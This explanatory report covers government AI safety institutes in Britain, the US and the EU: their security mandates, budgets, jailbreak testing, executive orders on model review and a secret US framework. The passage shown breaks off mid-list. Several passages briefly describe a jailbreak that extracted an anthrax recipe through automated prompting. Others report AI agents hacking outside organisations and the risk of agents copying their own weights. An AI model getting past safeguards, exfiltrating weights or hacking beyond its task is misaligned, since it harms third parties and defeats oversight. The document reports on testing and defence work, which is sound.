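# AI Safety Institutes in National Security: Mandates, Shared Evaluation and Compute Security

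## What AI safety institutes are

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023. The United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and several other countries followed, and the European Union gave comparable work to an office that also enforces its AI law. The British and American institutes are not regulators, and they test companies' models by agreement. They try to assess what the models can do and how easily someone could misuse them, then share the results with the developers and their own governments. Much of this is now security work. Testers examine whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon, and officials consider how to keep the model itself away from people who would misuse it.

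### Models, weights, compute and evaluations

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT are examples. "General-purpose" means that people can use the model for many different tasks and build it into a wide range of tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). Governments test these commercial products for weapons uses because the same model that drafts emails has also learned a good deal of chemistry.

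Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its output improves. Those numbers are the *model weights*. Anyone who copies the weight files can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer adds to its own service. Some developers keep the weights secret and give customers access over the internet, which makes a *closed model*. Others publish the weights, which makes an *open-weight model*. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model after release but can't recall published weights. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If the recent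 lag holds, a dangerous skill that testers find in a closed model will be available in a free download within a year.

*Compute* means the chips, servers, networks and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Frontier models need a lot of it, and only a handful of companies supply the most advanced chips, so governments can count and restrict these chips, which they cannot do with ideas.

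An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do. In spring 2026, the British institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. Other evaluations measure how well the *safeguards* hold, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax as a weapon. The chatbot declined, but after the experts used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. A successful attack like this proves that the safeguards can fail, while a failed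 attack is only weak evidence that they hold, because a more patient attacker might get through later.

### Why governments founded them

In 2023 much of what governments knew about frontier models came from the companies that made them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year, and later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. His government already had a Foundation Model Taskforce, which had been at work since April according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that a permanent institute would replace the taskforce, because "companies can't be left to mark their own homework".

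The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency. A consortium of outside organisations joined it in 2024 to advise on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium grew from about 200 partners to about 280, but that NIST published no record of its meetings or results.

Governments could have set up an official review of AI models before release, like those for drugs and cars, but an institute was quicker. It needed money, staff and developers willing to cooperate, but no new law, and it could report to ministers on a particular model within days. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States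 with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

That speed comes with dependence on the companies. The British institute has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. The institute also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot easily judge it. Pay is another constraint, since staff other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year. Some turned down packages worth millions to join. People who know frontier models well have usually worked for, or invested in, the firms that build them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined.

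There is some evidence that the institute's advice influences developers even though it has no power to enforce it. Its testers report each break to the company, which tries to fix it and replies. Between model generations, the time the testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system they had tested by December 2025 could still be bypassed in some way. Developers also had their own reasons to harden their models, so how much the institute contributed to the improvement is unknown.

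### How the main bodies compare

The table describes the British, American and European bodies as they are now, and the other four as they were when founded in 2024.

| Body | Host | Power over developers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office | None; voluntary agreements | Testing models, research on safeguards, advice to government |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None of its own; voluntary agreements | Unclassified security tests, assessments of foreign models, voluntary standards |
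| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand documents, run evaluations, order fixes and fine | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None | Coordinating test methods and guidance across ministries |
| Canada's institute | Innovation ministry | None | Research, partly through outside scientists |
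| South Korea's institute | A state-funded electronics laboratory under the science ministry | None | Research and evaluation |
| Singapore's institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | None | Research on testing methods |

AISI began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It belonged to the science ministry until 22 July 2026, when the government split up that ministry's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's website continued to list the science ministry as its parent after the move.

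The American body has had three names. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains. CAISI is now formally the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest change affected only the name. The task list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) matches, almost word for word, the one now on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. For convenience, this report calls the body CAISI at every date since June 2025.

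The European Union took a different approach, placing legal duties on makers of general-purpose models through the AI Act. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Makers of the most advanced models must deal with risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. Article 91 of the Act lets the AI Office demand information from a developer, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the answers fall short. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).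 One set covered the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations and protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

Legal power and testing capacity are held by different institutions. AISI has more than 100 technical staff but cannot compel anyone. The AI Office can compel every developer that sells in Europe, but its evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, though a panel of 60 independent experts supports it. CAISI is in the same country as the frontier developers but has the least money of the three, if the New York Times figures of about $10 million for CAISI in 2026 and £360 million for AISI are a guide. The difference is large, although the sums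 are not directly comparable because the American one covers a single year and the British one is the institute's total backing. In October 2026 the British government added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Voluntary access can also lapse. Britain has no major frontier developer of its own. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Critics want duties written into law. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government's plans that month contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers,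 ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. CAISI's own position is also insecure. Two directors left within about three months in 2026, and Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law to make it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

### Three kinds of security work

An announcement that an institute is "moving into security" can refer to at least three different jobs, done by different people.

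One task of AI safety institutes is to evaluate how a model could help a user carry out an attack. This is the core of what AISI and CAISI do, and CAISI's remit prioritises risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also tests models from rival countries for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has planted, although in that case the user is the one in danger.

Protecting a model's weights from theft or tampering is a separate job. Developers do most of this work, while government bodies write guidance. On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The guidance lists the copying of model weights as a particular concern, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). This includes cases where the copy is made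 by an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, so developers have to guard the weights against their own models as well as against spies.

Trade officials control who gets advanced computing, through export rules on chips and checks on who rents them. In the United States this is mainly the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which the Commerce Department listed among CAISI's partners in 2025. Institutes contribute evidence to this work. For example, when CAISI assesses Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, it gives officials some idea of what foreign developers can achieve with the chips they have.

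The jobs depend on one another. A test that shows a model is good at hacking also shows that its weights are worth stealing. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the institute tested, but still needs enough chips to run it at scale.

### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- **April 2023:** the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce starts work.
- **November 2023:** the Bletchley summit; the UK opens its AI Safety Institute.
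- **2024:** the US institute's consortium begins, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea open institutes.
- **November 2024:** the International Network, a group of national institutes, meets for the first time.
- **February 2025:** the UK institute changes "Safety" to "Security" in its name.
- **June 2025:** the US institute becomes CAISI.
- **August 2025:** EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
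- **April 2026:** AISI tests Anthropic's Mythos.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security, as Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, reported.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that an agent running on its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the first reported case of its kind according to Soares; AISI moves to the Cabinet Office.
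- **August 2026:** the EU AI Office gains its enforcement powers and uses them for the first time.
- **September 2026:** Executive Order 14434 leads to CAISI's present name.
- **October 2026:** US agencies publish practices for incidents with AI agents; the UK confirms that AISI is testing the latest models.

### The order of the work

Officials and developers involved in this work meet its tasks in a rough order. A government first decides what its institute is for and how much of that is security. It then divides the review of models between the institute and the intelligence agencies, which hold secrets that many testers are not allowed to see. The institute needs access to unreleased models, on terms that do not themselves cause a leak. Testers then check the models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and if a model is an agent, they have to keep it contained while they work.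 The next tasks are exchanging methods, results and access with allies, and deciding what to do when a result is bad. Developers protect their weights and governments work to secure AI computing throughout, but these tasks come last in the order because the tests show how much there is to protect.

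## Giving an institute security work

A government that gives its AI safety institute security work has to decide which risks the institute covers, which ministry it belongs to, which defence, police and cyber agencies it works with, and whether it can compel developers or only advise them. Britain and the United States had both begun security work before they renamed their institutes.

### What there is to decide

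An institute with about 100 technical staff can't test for every harm, so ministers have to leave some out. They usually keep weapons and hacking, because a single failure could do enormous damage and because many of the people who know how to test for them work for the state. A university group can measure whether a chatbot favours men's job applications, but it will struggle to find out whether the chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work. The risk is that nobody else will test for the harms ministers leave out.

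Britain has recently set up separate bodies for some related subjects instead of widening AISI's remit. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute, which studies jobs, productivity and living standards.

The choice of ministry affects who hears the results first and who can put pressure on the testers. A department next to the prime minister gives an institute more attention than a standards agency does, but puts it closer to the politicians who promote AI. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services, according to the department. The Cabinet Office now both encourages civil servants to use AI and houses the people who look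 for faults in AI systems. An institute can also lose staff when it moves. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a warning from Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random.

Defence laboratories and cyber agencies can tell testers what real attackers find difficult, information that is often missing from the public literature. But they also use AI and keep secrets, so an institute that relies heavily on them may be able to publish less.

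As for powers, companies may show more to testers who cannot fine them, but compulsion matters when a company would rather not cooperate.

### Britain's change of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks he wanted the institute to focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

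Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, to explain how the excluded subjects would be handled. His department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which involves checking that organisations adopt AI safely. He had also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He kept one risk on the list that did not involve criminals or hostile states, which was that AI models might cause harm without anyone directing them to.

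The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It works with AISI on "dual-use" science, which has uses in medicine or industry but can also aid a weapons programme. AI testers most need help with this science because a model can write fluently about a toxin and still get the chemistry wrong. The press release described the partnership in the future tense ("will"), while Kyle wrote in his letter that AISI's scientists were already collaborating closely with Dstl.

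The criminal misuse team was new. It works with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing. The first subject ministers named for the team was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, ministers had announced that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for that purpose.

AISI draws on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. In October 2026, after several cases in which models under test hacked outside organisations, ministers gave the two bodies and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport the joint task of working out how to contain and respond to incidents caused by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

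### The British law that has not arrived

The Labour government elected in 2024 planned to write testing into law. In its first King's Speech, that July, it promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported in June 2025 that the first plan was a short bill requiring companies to submit their models to AISI. By then ministers had postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle instead spoke of a "comprehensive" bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament.

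That bill did not appear either. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Because she said "most", the position of frontier developers remained open. In March 2026 there was still no bill and no consultation, as Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) complained. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, had not introduced a bill by September.

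Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which he defined as an AI system capable of seriously damaging British security. The second reading was due on 13 November 2026. The bill had no government backing, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further.

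Ministers have continued to say that they may legislate. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that regulation could follow if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and proposed amending a cyber security bill, already before Parliament, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the duty to report might fall on the operators of essential services, who are the victims, and not on the AI companies, ITPro reported. At the end of November Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but he still only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to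 draw a line in the sand*. More than two years after the King's Speech, the promised law still has no bill or timetable.

The British public would probably welcome a legal duty on developers. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of people in Britain wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses serious risks. Such a duty would still have limits. Before October 2026, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the newest models, so a British law would have forced an American company under that restriction to disobey one of the two governments.

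### The United States: security first, then the new name

On 20 November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute formed a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, known as TRAINS, which it also chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency;
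- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the cyber defence agency CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

They agreed to lend experts and equipment, develop tests together, and hold joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. The agreement covered nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

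By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The growth is hard to measure because the founding list contains four departments, or 14 bodies if each laboratory and named agency is counted separately. NIST did not name the newcomers in its notice.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute its new name in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he kept the security tests on its task list, and kept the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies as partners. The tasks he added had more to do with trade. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, assess the state of international AI competition, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help secure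 American dominance of AI standards. CAISI is therefore supposed to look for dangerous flaws in American products and also defend those products against foreign rules, and sooner or later a bad test result will make the two jobs conflict.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated much of this as assignments. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems, and study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The plan also recommended that NIST's consortium of outside organisations work on measurement that would "promote the development of AI". FedScoop reported that NIST later removed "safety" from the consortium's name as a result.

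CAISI has since moved closer to the president's staff. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with the Commerce Department. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the two men because of coordination problems with the department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), former officials described the arrangement as informal. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency has also had a formal part in reviewing models, which gives CAISI a much larger partner.

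### The dispute over the narrower scope

Michael Birtwhistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had excluded any attention to bias from AISI's work, Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwhistle said ministers had earlier promised to tackle a whole range of social harms through the institute. He also mentioned inequality, jobs and the environment.

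Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was concerned about defence and did not raise bias. She took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier models in defence and national security. She thought the models' weaknesses would be dangerous there, since an adversary might extract sensitive training data. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear such models before they were ready, and asked for independent evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

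The government answered that little had changed. Kyle (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and he told Onwurah that it brought the institute into line with public expectations. The record from 2023 partly supports him. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, states, "Both AI safety and security are in scope", so security was not a late addition. But the same sentence gives safety an equal place, and Birtwhistle was complaining about what had been dropped.

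AISI's later work supports Birtwhistle's point about bias. When Lloyd described the institute's subjects in October 2025, she named cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems, but not bias. The AI Economics Institute, which is outside AISI, does cover jobs.

Under its new name, though, AISI still has a remit beyond weapons and crime. It ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published them in *Science*, and The New York Times reported its finding that chatbots can swing political opinions. In November 2026 it sent the prime minister a letter about human control, which most people would call a safety question. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI's experts were highly uncertain but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it,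 and they found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

AISI's published results give little support to Khlaaf's fear of lenient testing, since none of the leading models comes out well in them, though outsiders cannot tell whether its unpublished work for defence is equally strict. Her point about industry looks stronger. On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government now depends on the companies it tests for access, research and free services, so officials have good reason not to offend them, although none of this shows that AISI has softened a finding.

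In the United States, the White House went further than Kyle in its Action Plan, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. One of the six working groups in NIST's renamed consortium still covers "bias effects". It works with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the spy agencies' research funder, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. The purpose is to help intelligence analysts use language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). This work may give analysts a more reliable tool, but it probably won't make a noticeable difference to job applicants whom a model treats unfairly.

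All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that only some countries turned their institutes toward security work. Japan's institute, in its September 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety, listed fairness and inclusion, privacy and misinformation alongside security. Its position in government helps explain this breadth, since it belongs to an agency under the economy ministry and coordinates guidance for many ministries and the businesses they deal with. A business launching a customer chatbot is more likely to face a discrimination complaint than a question about nerve agents.

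### Telling a change of work from a change of name

Ministers can rename an institute without changing its work, but hiring can offer some evidence of a change. AISI's staff include people from the intelligence agencies, and in May 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI work at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. This is consistent with AISI doing more security work. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, the first after only days. Arvind Raman, who runs the office above CAISI, then took over as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

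Partnerships are easy to announce, so their products matter more than the number of partners. A test that carries the names of both the institute and its partner is good evidence of a working partnership, as is a joint task with a named owner, such as the one ministers gave AISI and the NCSC. The number of agencies in TRAINS shows that many officials attend, but not how many models they have tested together.

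Published tests are the most direct evidence, because readers can see which dangers the testers chose and whether they looked at both foreign and domestic models. AISI meets this standard. Its comparison of open and closed models on hacking tasks includes Chinese systems, as Kyle had asked. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August 2026 Congress was asking why. It is hard for outsiders to know why an institute has stopped publishing. Its work may have become secret, its political superiors may dislike the results, or it may have too few people to finish the tests. A list of the models tested, with dates and subjects, would help outsiders tell these reasons apart and would reveal little to an attacker.

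An institute's budget indicates whether it can do what its new remit demands. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's $10 million, although CAISI has the longer task list. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to put CAISI into law as the Center for AI *Security* and Innovation and to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That would double CAISI's budget but leave it at less than a quarter of AISI's. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody could yet say how much money or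 how many experts the job required.

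## Dividing model review between the institute and intelligence agencies

Since June 2026 the United States has divided the review of new AI models between CAISI, a civilian body, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. The NSA's director decides whether a model is so good at hacking that the government should see it early. Britain leaves such testing to AISI, with support from the country's cyber agency. The American arrangement is harder to judge because officials have kept most of its rules secret.

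### What each kind of body does better

Security agencies know more than civilian testers about real attacks. Suppose a model finds a way to break into a common office router. Civilian testers can measure how long the model took and how often it succeeded, but they may not know whether foreign spies have used the same method for years, in which case the model adds little to the danger, or whether no known attacker has ever managed it. The classified record of what attackers can already do is probably the best guide to what level of skill should count as dangerous.

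Civilian institutes have had more practice with the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have made theirs available for testing before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes. This experience matters because a badly designed test can make a capable model look weak. The NSA was gaining experience too. American media reported in May 2026 that it had obtained and was testing Anthropic's Mythos, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). The NSA has no obvious advantage in testing for biological and chemical weapons risks. Many of the government's specialists in those fields work at national laboratories and health agencies, which CAISI already works with through the TRAINS taskforce.

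Neither body is independent of the president. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said in May that "independent and rigorous" measurement was essential, but he got the job because the White House had abruptly asked his predecessor, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign systems. A model that discovers unknown software flaws is useful to the agency as well as dangerous, and the agency may prefer to keep secret a flaw that a civilian tester would report to the software's maker.

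Some developers have said publicly which body they prefer. OpenAI called in June for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's testing and its relationships with the companies. Analysts told the same newspaper that companies might change their release plans if they feared that national-security officials would find a model risky and delay it. Developers that sell abroad have another reason for caution, because foreign customers may wonder what an American spy agency did with a model before it went on sale.

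A civilian body can also publish more. CAISI used to share findings with the public and other researchers, and analysts thought this was unlikely to continue under the security agencies. Neither kind of body is clearly faster. AISI took only six days to publish its findings on Mythos. The NSA has far more staff and secure computers than any institute, but the people who have to fix the model are often engineers without a security clearance, who can't read classified results.

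### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on model review, gave three departments 60 days to design a test and an accompanying procedure. The Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War, acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through the head of CISA.

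| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified hacking test and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National cyber director, president's science adviser, NIST's director (for the Commerce Department) |
| Designate a particular model | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA director, other defence officials as appropriate |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA, with developers | The same officials as for the test |
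| Choose partners for early access | Government and developer together | Nobody named |

The order gives NIST's director a say in the test and the framework, but does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST's director about a particular model. It does not mention CAISI.

A model that passes the threshold becomes a *covered frontier model*. Trump did not set the threshold himself, but he limited the test to "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI still leads unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks, according to NIST, but the order gives nobody the power to designate a model because of those risks.

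The label is meant to help defenders as well as warn officials. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government early access, and then work with it to choose "trusted partners" who may use the model before everyone else. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also had the Treasury form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

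Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The disclaimer does not limit the government's powers outside that section, including the export controls that officials used against Anthropic later in June. A company that felt forced into a review could not use the disclaimer to sue, because under section 5 the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

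The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money.

### When the 30 days run

Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a covered model "to other trusted partners". Many reports gave a different end point for this access. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, described a programme for sharing models before public release.

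The difference can amount to weeks. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 July and to the public on 1 August. Under the order's wording, officials could have the model from 1 June, 61 days before the public. If the window were counted back from the public release instead, it would open on 2 July, when the banks already had the model. The order's wording lets the NSA look for problems before anyone else outside the company can use the model, but the developer must also have a model worth testing much earlier. If engineers keep training it after 1 June, the government may review a version that the developer never releases.

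The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. An earlier draft allowed 90. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed the version with the 30-day limit, according to Lawfare.

### The contest over CAISI

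The struggle over who would run the reviews began before Trump signed the order. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models to test. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement was gone from the department's website within a week, and that neither the department nor the White House would explain why. According to Hindustan Times, people familiar with the matter later said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order.

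The same people described the order as a victory for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who both wanted security to count for more in the reviews. Other officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross and others then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, and a presidential memorandum on national security that June left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow down the industry no matter who ran the tests. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

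Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, some of whom had an interest in the outcome, but the text of the order supports its main point. Trump gave the NSA the power to designate models and did not mention CAISI. CAISI still continued to test models internally, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after its release in mid-June, and issued guidance jointly with the NSA in October.

### The unpublished framework

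*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. On 4 August they described it to invited companies and said they would not publish it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but defines neither term. If that is right, officials have more discretion than the order suggests, since the order mentions only hacking. Several officials from different parts of the administration take part in the reviews. Open-weight models are exempt, and the framework expressly leaves them unrestricted after release. The exemption makes some practical sense, because nobody can recall published weights. But open models now trail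 closed ones at hacking by only a few months, so reviewing closed models gives defenders little extra time.

The secrecy also meant that companies that had not heard the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. She noted that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

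Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accepts that frontier models need rigorous testing but objects that the executive is choosing which products companies can release without legislation authorizing it to do so. A White House spokesperson replied that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would broadcast them, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

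On 30 October the government refused to release anything. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and it had to list them for the court case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from 24 May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority;
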